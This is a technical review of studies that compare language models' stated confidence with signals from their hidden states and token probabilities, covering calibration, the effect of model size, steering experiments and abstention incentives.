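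Taking the plain average of stated confidence and agreement (the share of samples that match the most common answer) worked better. With two samples, the AUROC in mathematics was 0.842. A vote between two samples can't improve accuracy, because the method breaks ties at random, so this gain must come from a better confidence score. Agreement evidently contains information that the models' stated percentages lack.

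### Closed models by tier and release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the parameter counts of their leading models, so researchers can compare the models only by price tier, release and reasoning effort. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and put them to fifteen models from the three companies, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

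Within each generation, the larger tier had the better Brier score (lower is better). Claude Opus scored better than Claude Sonnet at every release, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 against 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Release date predicted scores less well. Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest models, but its score was worse than those of the older Gemini 2.5 models and the worst of the fifteen models. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

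Much of the advantage of the larger tiers could come from accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards. Comparing each score with a simple baseline removes most of that effect. A model that answers a share a of the questions correctly and always states a as its confidence scores a(1 − a). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so its baseline is 0.143, and varying its confidence from question to question lowered its score by 0.040. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini. That is 0.103 below the volunteer's baseline of 0.208. The best models matched the volunteer's score, but Gemini's depended more on accuracy and less on knowing which answers to doubt.

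The mix of questions also makes it easier for models to state good confidence levels than it would be in ordinary use. A quarter of the questions are unanswerable, while most of the models do well on the calculations, so a model can separate many right answers from wrong ones just by recognising the type of question. The models did state about 25% confidence on the unanswerable questions, which was if anything too low, because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time.

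Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, but at high effort the score was 0.121. With 200 questions, the last two scores are practically equal, and the improvement from low effort may partly reflect better answers.

Refusal rates on this test would be a misleading measure of doubt. Most refusals came on the questions about exact wording, where OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. Anthropic's models almost never refused and instead expressed doubt through lower percentages. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite a finding from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining unanswerable questions. So models trained to reason may give better confidence percentages but be worse at abstaining.

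### What accuracy-only grading rewards

One explanation for poor abstention concerns how tests score answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and declining earns zero. Guessing is then never worse, however small p is. If a wrong answer costs λ points, the average for guessing becomes

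p − λ(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of one point, a model should decline whenever it is less than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, whenever it is less than 75% sure. Accuracy-only grading sets λ to zero, so developers who train or select models for high scores on such tests have no reason to favour those that admit ignorance.

The incentive to guess doesn't go away as models grow. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest with a 10% chance of being right. It scores 46 on average and makes 54 errors. If it declined whenever it didn't know, it would score 40 with no errors. A large model that knows 80 answers scores 82 by guessing, with 18 errors, and 80 by declining. Guessing adds 6 points to the small model's score and only 2 to the large one's, but it never lowers either score. By this argument,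 larger models should make fewer errors without declining a larger share of the questions they can't answer.

Shen's flat confidence levels are compatible with this argument, since a test that ignores stated confidence doesn't penalize a model for sounding confident when it is unsure. But they are weak support, because a model that had only learned to imitate confident writing would behave the same way. The argument also doesn't imply that larger models can't tell which answers are doubtful. GPT-OSS-120B ranks its answers fairly well by stated confidence, and a model could do that even if it never declined a question.

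Scoring the stated probability changes the incentive. If a model can only guess at a four-option question, stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Stating 90% gives 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.61, more than three times as bad, so a developer selecting models by this score would favour those that state low confidence when guessing.

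## Internal and stated confidence measured on the same questions

Stated confidence gets better at ranking answers as models get larger in some families, but hardly changes in others. To find out whether it improves as fast as the signal in the hidden states, researchers need both scores from the same model on the same questions. They can't compare a probe's AUROC from one study with a stated AUROC from another, because changing only the subject of the questions can change the score a lot, as Del and colleagues found with law and business questions. Researchers also have to define what "faster" means when comparing the two signals.

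### Two measures of "faster"

The obvious measure of how much a signal improves with model size is its raw gain, A₂ − A₁, where A₁ is its AUROC in the smaller model and A₂ is its AUROC in the larger one. When stated confidence has a larger raw gain than the internal signal, the gap between them narrows.

Raw gains are hard on whichever signal starts ahead. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, while stated confidence that starts at 0.5 could gain ten times as much. The second measure divides the gain by the distance that was left:

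share closed = (A₂ − A₁)/(1 − A₁)

This is the proportional fall in ranking mistakes, because 1 − A₁ is the share of right-wrong pairs that the smaller model's signal puts in the wrong order, counting ties as half.

Whether the probe or stated confidence improves more with model size can depend on how improvement is measured. On questions about which country a city is in, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was 0.732 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.880 for a 70-billion-parameter one, while the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.500 and 0.694. Stated confidence gained more in absolute terms (0.194 against 0.148), so the gap shrank from 0.232 to 0.186. But the probe closed 55% of its remaining distance to a perfect AUROC of 1 (0.148/0.268), while stated confidence closed only 39% (0.194/0.500). Only the AUROCs come from the paper; the other figures are calculated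 from them.

P and S are the smaller model's AUROCs for the probe and for stated confidence, with P the higher. The measures disagree when the raw gain of stated confidence is between 1 and (1 − S)/(1 − P) times the probe's. This range is wider when the probe starts further ahead. On the city questions the upper limit is 1.87, and stated confidence gained 1.31 times as much as the probe, so the measures disagree.

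If both signals close the same share s of their remaining distance, the new gap is (1 − s)(P − S). For example, a gap of 0.30 becomes 0.24 when both close a fifth. The raw gap should therefore narrow somewhat even if hidden states and stated confidence improve at the same proportional rate, so a shrinking gap is weak evidence that stated confidence is improving proportionally faster.

### From an 8B Llama to a 70B Llama

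The same calculation works for all six sets of questions in that study. A negative gap means stated confidence ranked the questions better than the probe did, and a negative share means the signal got worse.

| Questions | Probe, 8B | Probe, 70B | Stated, 8B | Stated, 70B | Gap, 8B | Gap, 70B | Share closed, probe | Share closed, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.502 | 0.580 | 0.302 | 0.246 | 11% | 16% |
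| Birth years | 0.722 | 0.708 | 0.499 | 0.594 | 0.223 | 0.114 | −5% | 19% |
| Cities | 0.732 | 0.880 | 0.500 | 0.694 | 0.232 | 0.186 | 55% | 39% |
| Arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.835 | 0.623 | 0.913 | 0.235 | −0.078 | −16% | 77% |
| Medals | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.500 | 0.665 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 28% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.499 | 0.540 | 0.598 | −0.006 | −0.099 | −8% | 13% |

The probe's score minus the stated-confidence score falls from the smaller model to the larger one on all six question sets. On GSM8K, stated confidence leads at both sizes, and its lead grows. On arithmetic, the probe leads in the smaller model and stated confidence leads in the larger one. Measured by how much of its shortfall from a perfect score each closes, the probe improves faster only on cities, though the two are close on medals.

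Stated confidence mostly improves faster than the probe between the 8B and 70B models, but the comparison is unreliable, mainly because only the 70B model seems to be instruction-tuned. On four of the six sets, the 8B model's stated AUROC is within 0.002 of 0.5, which is what a constant reply would score. The 8B model may not have followed the instruction to give a percentage. That prompt contained no worked examples, which a base model often needs before it will follow a format, although the prompt for the answers themselves contained three. Instruction tuning could therefore account for much of the gain in stated AUROC from 8B to 70B.

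The choice of layer also affects the results, because the layer chosen on trivia worked poorly for the 70B model on mathematics. The researchers also report the AUROC at the best layer for each set except birth years. With those somewhat inflated figures, the probe closes 79% of its remaining distance on arithmetic, compared with 77% for stated confidence, and 17% compared with 13% on GSM8K. By this measure, the probe improves faster than stated confidence on three of the five sets. The raw gap between the two still narrows on four sets, but widens slightly on GSM8K, from 0.008 to 0.027.

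Dividing by the distance to 1 also assumes that a score of 1 is possible. If grading errors and ambiguous questions kept every signal from scoring above 0.9 on trivia, the probe would have closed 23% of the available distance and stated confidence 20%, which would reverse the result in the table.

Sampling error is a smaller concern, at least for the probe, whose AUROC had a standard deviation of at most 0.035 across test folds. On cities, moving the two AUROCs by one standard deviation in opposite directions leaves the probe's share between 46% and 63%, still above the 39% for stated confidence.

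A second pair in the same study shows the opposite result. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter model on a Qwen model, so the closest comparison is with Qwen 2.5 7B. From the smaller model to the larger, the gap is unchanged on trivia, narrows on GSM8K and widens on the other four sets, most of all on cities, from 0.084 to 0.302. The average gap over the six sets rises from 0.138 to 0.185, whereas in the Llama pair it falls from 0.194 to 0.079. The DeepSeek model's stated confidence ranked questions worse than the much smaller Qwen's on five of the six sets. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length but had to reply here with only a percentage, so training is again at least as good an explanation as size.

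The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have average gaps between 0.138 and 0.200. The 32B model's average gap is also in that range. The 70B model's is well below it, but one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason.

### Agreement between statements and token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues covered many more models, but they used no probe and tested whether stated confidence and token-probability confidence are correlated. Their 30 models come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and most have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. On eight multiple-choice tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply. Token-probability confidence was the probability of the chosen option among those listed. On two further tasks with free-form answers, TriviaQA and a set of questions about passages, they used semantic entropy from five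 samples instead.

The average correlation of 0.135 is across individual questions within a multiple-choice task. The correlation rises to 0.483 when each point is the mean confidence of one model on one task with one prompt. Much of this higher correlation arises because instruction-tuned models score higher than base models on both measures. Among base models alone, the correlation between averages is 0.261, and among instruction-tuned models it is −0.005. A user deciding which answers to check needs the two measures to agree on individual questions, where they show little agreement.

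Across individual questions, the correlation between internal and stated confidence tends to rise with model size in base models, but it stays flat or falls in instruction-tuned models.

Zhang and colleagues explain both trends by how widely stated confidence and token probabilities vary. Small base models mostly give their confidence as 8 or 10, which leaves little variation to correlate with token probabilities, while larger base models use more of the scale. In instruction-tuned models, it is the token probabilities that vary too little, because they crowd towards 1 as the models grow. A scale from 0 to 10 can't express the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, because both round to 10.

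A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the stated number is a fixed multiple of the token probability plus random noise, and the two have a correlation of r. If the standard deviation of the token probabilities shrinks to a fraction u of its former value and the noise stays the same, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

It drops to about 0.11 with r = 0.5 and u = 0.2, although the model turns probabilities into statements in the same way as before.

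The trend has exceptions, such as the 7B base version of Qwen 2.5, which gave less varied ratings than the 3B version. A new release can also matter as much as size. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of the 14B base model's ratings fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the generation's average correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218. Between Llama 3 and 3.1, the 8B model's ratings instead became more varied, and its correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.126.

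In a regression that holds spread, accuracy, task and tuning constant, the correlation rises by 0.011 for each extra billion parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.018. The interval is probably too narrow because the 363 combinations of model, task and prompt come from only 30 models. The regression also fits one slope for base and instruction-tuned models, although their trends differ.

For free-form answers to trivia questions, results for individual models show little effect of size on the correlation between stated confidence and low semantic entropy. In the chat versions of Llama 2, the correlation was 0.433 at 7B and 0.469 at 13B. An instruction-tuned 3B Llama from a later release reached 0.591, while the 8B model from the release just before that one reached only 0.318.

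None of this measures the internal-stated gap, because agreement between ratings and token probabilities doesn't show how well either tracks correctness. Models did badly on a task that asks which misspelling of a film or band name is funny, yet their ratings agreed unusually well with their token probabilities. Conversely, a large model's token probabilities might all lie between 0.99 and 1 and still rank its answers perfectly, while its ratings hardly agree with them. So the flat or falling trend in agreement among instruction-tuned models doesn't show that they are getting worse at stating confidence.

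Zhang and colleagues told three base models to make their confidence ratings reflect the probabilities from their final layer, but this didn't improve the correlation between the two. The average correlation went from 0.266 to 0.223, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Praising the model before the question raised its average rating from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered the correlation to 0.130.

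### Both signals on the same answers

Four studies from 2026 score both stated confidence and either a probe or token probabilities on the same answers. Sarfati and colleagues used news forecasts. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted mistakes in arithmetic problems. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested models that answer questions about photographs. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, probes and repeated sampling in one family of models.

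| Models and questions | Signal compared with stated confidence | Result for that signal | Result for stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, news forecasts | Probe for correctness | AUROC 0.756, ECE 0.044 | AUROC 0.758, ECE 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, news forecasts | Probe for correctness | AUROC 0.768, ECE 0.054 | AUROC 0.669, ECE 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, news forecasts | Probe for correctness | AUROC 0.783, ECE 0.102 | AUROC 0.691, ECE 0.255 |
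| Qwen and Llama, 3B to 8B, arithmetic | Probe for a planted mistake | AUROC 0.47 to 0.53 for a spoiled answer | Two values, with similar error rates |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, dim photographs | Token probability | AUROC 0.92 | AUROC 0.61 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, very dark photographs | Token probability | AUROC 0.62 | AUROC 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 7B pooled, facts and maths | Probe for disagreement among samples | Brier 0.152, ECE 0.034 | Brier 0.171, ECE 0.033 |

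The tasks and signals in these studies differ too much for the results to show a trend with model size, but the results do show how much the gap between internal and stated confidence depends on what a study compares.

### A tie in ranking, and two gaps of about 0.1

For the forecasting model, the gap in AUROC is practically zero, and the probe is better only in calibration. Eternis, which developed the model, co-wrote the study.

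The two GLM models, which the researchers did not train for forecasting, differ in size but have almost the same gap (0.099 and 0.092). Training for forecasting may have taught the 8B model to state probabilities that rank well, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In the GLM experiments, the probe reads the model's reasoning up to just before the final answer. That reasoning sometimes mentions an answer or a probability, so the probe may partly be picking up what the model has already stated. Sarfati and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the replies that contained such mentions. The gap was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111) in the remaining 423 replies from GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) in the remaining 1,747 from GLM-4.5-Air. The intervals overlap, so this is not evidence that the gap changes with model size.

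In forecasting, both signals seem to be largely formed before the model reasons. Probes on the 8B model that read the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. In a 32B model from the same family, the confidence stated when researchers forced an immediate answer had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence stated after reasoning. So for these forecasts, it probably matters little that one study used an early probe and another used a percentage stated at the end.

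The two signals also usually move in the same direction when the evidence changes. The researchers removed a news article from the prompt, or inserted a misleading one, in 1,792 cases, and the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of them. That is far closer agreement than Zhang and colleagues found, but it concerns changes within each question, where difficulty stays fixed.

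Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector" because its output also changed when the written reasoning did not. Removing an article clearly shifted the forecast in 460 cases. In 107 of them, the reasoning changed no more than it ordinarily varies, and the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of those 107. The label is a little strong, because the stated probability moved in those cases too, so a reader would have seen the change in confidence and missed only the reason for it.

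### Detecting a planted mistake

Goel and colleagues report the largest contrast between internal signals and stated confidence, but the two concern different things. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's own answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Some wrong answers were off by one, some were ten times too large, and some used the wrong unit or operation. A linear probe separated contexts with a planted mistake from clean ones with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of mistake left out of its training, so it wasn't just detecting one type of mistake.

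The same probe score did not predict whether the mistake would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). In standard mode, none of the models hedged in any of its 258 replies. When asked to rate their confidence, the models used only two values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable.

The probe's chance-level prediction in the second test is not very surprising, because that test uses only contexts that contain a planted mistake. The probe has learned to give all of those contexts a high score and was not trained to rank them. Orgad and colleagues trained their probes on whether the answer was right, and those probes did far better on word problems.

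The test is also small. The 258 replies cover 86 problems in each of three conditions, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. A planted mistake can spoil an answer only if the model would otherwise have got it right, so each AUROC is based on at most 27 spoiled answers. Problems that the model got wrong either way count as "not spoiled", which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

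In the paper's title, "knowing" means that the hidden states distinguish a corrupted context from a clean one, and "saying" means rating confidence in a later answer. The study shows that stated confidence is uninformative on these problems, but it doesn't measure a gap between internal and stated confidence in the strict sense, because the probe and the rating assess different things. A closer match would be to ask the model whether any earlier step is wrong and compare its reply with the probe's detection score.

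The second measure of "faster", the share of the remaining distance closed, becomes large and unstable near the top of the scale. In the study's two Llama models, for example, the AUROC for detecting a planted mistake at the last token rose from 0.985 at 3B to 0.993 at 8B. This gain of only 0.008 closed 53% of the remaining distance to a perfect score of 1.

### One wrong answer in a hundred

Ferdous's study shows that a large gap can be fragile. The study tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 photographs of food, with four answer options each, then repeated the test after blurring, darkening, compressing or tilting the pictures. It measured internal confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, so it provides no evidence about probes.

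On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL's token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 and its stated confidence had one of 0.49. But the model answered 99 of the 100 questions correctly. With a single error, the AUROC is the share of right answers that score above it, so 0.92 means that the error ranked below about 91 of the 99 right answers. The published interval of 0.86 to 0.97 can't account for the chance that the model would have erred on a different photograph. Ferdous describes the difference as statistically robust in four conditions, but at least three of them have only one wrong answer.

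Conditions with more errors are better evidence. On moderately dim photographs, where the model made 8 errors, the AUROC was 0.92 for token probability and 0.61 for stated confidence. On photographs with heavy glare, where it made 13 errors, the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.69. A real gap seems likely in these two conditions. But there was no such gap on very dark photographs, which had by far the most errors. The model got 78 of 100 wrong, about what guessing would give, and the AUROC was 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence, with widely overlapping intervals. Its stated confidence still averaged 0.87.

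The second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable percentage in only one of five trial attempts, so it has no stated score to compare. Ferdous notes that the effect of model size on the gap is untested.

### Four sizes of Qwen 2.5

Ghosh and colleagues' study comes closest to the design needed to answer the question. It tests instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, plus the 7B base model, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of math questions. For each question, the researchers asked the model for its confidence in several ways, read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and sampled ten answers.

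Their main comparison uses 842 test questions that had all three signals. For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to probabilities. They trained the probe to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, much as a semantic-entropy probe does.

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE with ten equal-width bins, at 0.033, compared with 0.034 for the probe and 0.068 for agreement among samples. The probabilities converted from stated confidence had been calibrated, as the probe's had, so the probe lacked its usual advantage. But the converted probabilities mostly stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set they never exceeded 50%.

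The signals differ in how much their discrimination lowers the Brier score, a quantity called resolution. With 28% accuracy, resolution could be at most about 0.202. Stated confidence reached 0.032 (16% of the maximum), the probe 0.052 (25%) and agreement among samples 0.064 (31%). These figures pool easy and hard sets of questions, so a signal that only distinguished the easy sets from the hard ones would still show some resolution.

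The confidence the researchers measured would have depended heavily on how they asked for it. In one format, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In another, it could answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. The pairwise rank correlations among these two formats and the five labels were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the numeric format, 87% of replies were 90 or higher. The model chose to pass on more than a quarter of those same questions, although passing only makes sense below a confidence of two-thirds. The base model used almost only the two extreme labels, and the researchers had to exclude it. That makes it more plausible that the 8B Llama's AUROCs of 0.50 came from a format it couldn't handle.

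The size of the gap, and perhaps its trend as models grow, could therefore depend on the format.

The main comparison pools all the model sizes, so it doesn't show how the gap changes with size, but the probe scores are available by size. Five of the six question sets have usable probes for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B instruction-tuned models. The best layer's AUROC, averaged over those five sets, was 0.812, 0.811 and 0.801 respectively, so the hidden states became no better at predicting disagreement as the models grew. The study split each model's answers at the median entropy for that model and question set. About half the questions therefore count as uncertain at every size, and a change in accuracy can't produce or hide a trend by changing that share.

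In Shen's results for the same three models, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from about chance at 1.5B to about 0.58 at 7B. Together, the two studies suggest that stated confidence in this family catches up slightly with the internal signal, which stays level over that range. This evidence is weak because the studies use different questions, and one predicts disagreement while the other predicts correctness.

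Splitting Ghosh and colleagues' matched questions by model size would be a more direct test, but there may be too few of them. A change in the gap depends on four AUROCs, two at each size, each with its own sampling error. With 1,000 questions per size, half of them answered correctly, and AUROCs of about 0.75 for the probe and 0.65 for stated confidence, the standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 on the change. The 842 matched questions average 84 for each combination of model and question set, which gives a margin of about 0.22. These margins assume the four errors are independent, and using the same questions throughout usually makes the margin somewhat smaller. Most of the changes in the Llama pair were between 0.05 and 0.11, so a study would need thousands of graded questions at every size to measure such changes precisely.

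## Why the two diverge, and training that brings them together

In most of the studies that measured both, hidden states ranked a model's answers better than its stated confidence did, often by about 0.1 AUROC. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The model computes something like its chance of being right, but that signal doesn't reach the words.
- The words report something else, such as the model's readiness to commit to its answer.
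- The probe extracts information that the model itself never uses.

How to interpret a trend with model size depends on which of these explanations is right. If the model's stated confidence just doesn't reflect the internal signal, some extra training might fix that at any size. If the model never uses the information the probe reads, a gap that widens with size could simply mean that larger models' hidden states are easier to read.

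A probe's AUROC can't show why the internal signal and stated confidence diverge. A better experiment is to edit the hidden state along the direction the probe found and check whether the stated confidence and other behaviour, such as declining to answer, change. Another is to raise the penalty for a wrong answer before the model states its confidence. The penalty doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so it should change the stated confidence only if that reflects how committed the model is to its answer.

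| If the cause is | Editing the correctness signal | Raising the penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that doesn't reach the words | Changes behaviour but not the number | Changes behaviour but not the number |
| Words that report commitment | Changes the number only if it changes readiness to commit | Changes both |
| Information the model never uses | Changes neither | No prediction |

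The editing experiment also needs random edits of the same size for comparison. The studies below each cover part of this design.

### Two directions at nearly a right angle

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the internal signal is lost before the model states its confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mostly as base models. They used one prompt to get only an answer and another to get only a rating from 0 to 100 of how sure the model was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. They then fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model's 50 sampled answers were right, and another to predict its stated confidence.

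In Qwen, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on test questions and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two probes' weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

That angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because two probes can have weights at a right angle and still give identical scores. Suppose two entries of the hidden state always have the same value, and one probe reads only the first entry while the other reads only the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but their scores are always the same. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property, because a single direction can mislead. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as between random sets (79°), which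 makes a hidden overlap less likely.

The angle also depends on how the researchers found the directions. When they used differences between averages instead of fitted weights, the cosine reached 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt. With a prompt for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging confidence. However, that prompt has the model give its rating first. The researchers also took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the prompt's wording may be responsible instead.

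In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues report a similar result for confidence expressed through wording. They find that a single linear feature governs how uncertain a reply sounds, and that it correlates only moderately with semantic uncertainty.

### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar then tested whether the direction for stated confidence controls the number the model states. They asked a model each question with eleven prompts that called for different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the model stated less than 25% from the average when it stated more than 75%. They averaged these differences over questions to get the steering direction, rescaled it to the usual length of a hidden state, and added a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model wrote its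 rating. The table gives the average stated confidence, in percent.

| Model | MATH, −0.75 | MATH, unsteered | MATH, +0.75 | TruthfulQA, −0.75 | TruthfulQA, unsteered | TruthfulQA, +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 24.0 | 54.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 | 38.7 | 51.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.6 | 60.2 | 64.1 |

The direction clearly controls the model's stated confidence, though only weakly for Qwen on TruthfulQA. It also still works to some extent after instruction tuning. A direction taken from the base Llama cut the instruction-tuned version's average stated confidence from 87.8% to 11.4%. But the direction comes from prompts that told the model how confident to be, so steering may work much like giving it that instruction.

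The unsteered averages also vary between experiments. Llama's average on MMLU is 48.5% in one and 18.7% in another, so something besides steering must have differed.

To improve calibration, the researchers used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength. For each question, the probe predicted how often the model would be right, and they applied the strength that usually produces a matching confidence rating. They then averaged 50 steered ratings.

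| Model on MATH | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes the improvement as four to seven times, but its ECEs give a range of 3.4 to 10.6 times. The gain is large either way, and it shows that the probe's estimates are good and that researchers can move the model's stated confidence closer to them. It doesn't show that the model uses those estimates, because the researchers connected the probe to the stated confidence themselves, and their procedure would work even if the model had never used the information.

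### Whether confidence means commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tests whether stated confidence is about something other than correctness. A model answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and chooses whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know", a choice it had no information about when it rated its confidence. The eight models include Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, as well as some that reason before answering, such as GPT-OSS-120B.

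Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The average gap was about the same for models that reason and models that don't. Token-probability confidence had about the same AUROC for both.

This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence means commitment. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right and declines to answer whenever the estimate is below 60%. The estimate perfectly predicts whether the model will answer, but it predicts correctness only as well as the model can judge its own answers.

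Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. For each model and question set, he fitted a line that predicts stated confidence from token-probability confidence, and kept the residual, which is the actual value minus the predicted one. If the line predicts 70 for an answer and the model states 85, the residual is +15. If stated confidence contained extra information about correctness, answers with positive residuals would be right more often.

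| What remains in the models that don't reason first | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing what token probability explains | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, after removing what stated confidence explains | 0.69 | 0.63 |

These figures are medians across eight combinations of model and question set. The remaining part of stated confidence still helps predict whether the model will stand by its answer, but not whether the answer is correct. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate component reflecting the model's commitment to its answer.

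The same pattern could come from mistakes in judging correctness. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right and the same token probability, but the model gives one 70% confidence and the other 50%, then commits only to answers above 60%. The residuals of +10 and −10 points predict which answer it commits to but not which is correct, even though both stated numbers are only estimates of correctness. Kumaran expects such noise to predict neither outcome, but that is true only if the noise affects the stated number and not the choice. The analysis therefore shows that stated confidence departs from the evidence in ways that also affect the model's decisions. It doesn't show that the model is reporting its willingness to stand by an answer, so an experiment that varies the penalty for errors would be useful.

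Kumaran also probed Gemma 4 31B's hidden states just after it answered, a position that *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* had linked to stated confidence. A linear probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The model's stated ratings and token probabilities together predicted correctness about as well, so on these questions the hidden states held little information about correctness that the outputs didn't reveal. Most of that information was in the token probabilities, and the stated ratings did not reflect it.

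Steering gave some evidence that the model uses at least some of the information a probe reads. The directions for token probability and stated confidence partly overlap, and pushing Gemma 4's hidden state along the part specific to either one changed how often it declined to answer. This result comes from one model and 200 test questions. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

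### What a probe can read from a network with random weights

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probe can find before a model has learned to report it. The researchers gave OLMo 3 models nine short sentences and altered the hidden states at one of them by adding a vector four times as long as a typical hidden state. They asked the model which sentence it was, and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

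After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe for the 32-billion-parameter model was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was right 11.1% of the time. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. So the model learned to report the information without instruction tuning or any training aimed at this task, but long after the probe could read it.

The probe reached 37.2% even before pretraining, when the weights were random, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A random network can carry a trace of the altered sentence forward, but it hasn't learned to use that trace. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) model showed the same effect. With a vector half as long, the probe reached 27.6% for the 7B model and 30.5% for the 32B model, and the results from different runs overlapped.

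These experiments don't test uncertainty, and a large artificial change to a hidden state is probably much easier to detect than a wrong answer. A random network also can't know who wrote a novel, so the result doesn't show that correctness probes read information the model never uses. But for correctness probes too, a high score isn't evidence that the model has the information in a form it can use, even when the model's own reports are at chance.

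The measured gap can also depend on details of the test. When Rubin and colleagues altered the sentence at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released 32B model's accuracy was 37.7%, while the probe still reached 83.1%. Someone who tested only layer 6 might have concluded that the model was bad at reporting the change.

A random network could also be a useful control for correctness probes. Researchers could run trivia questions through an untrained network with the same architecture as the trained model, then train a probe on its hidden states to predict which questions the trained model gets right. The probe could use only information in the questions themselves, as a text-only classifier does.

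*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for checking whether information is in a form that can become words. The lens estimates the average effect, over a thousand prompts, that a small change to a hidden state would have on the tokens a model produces, now or later. This assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, and most of the model's internal features lie outside the space they form.

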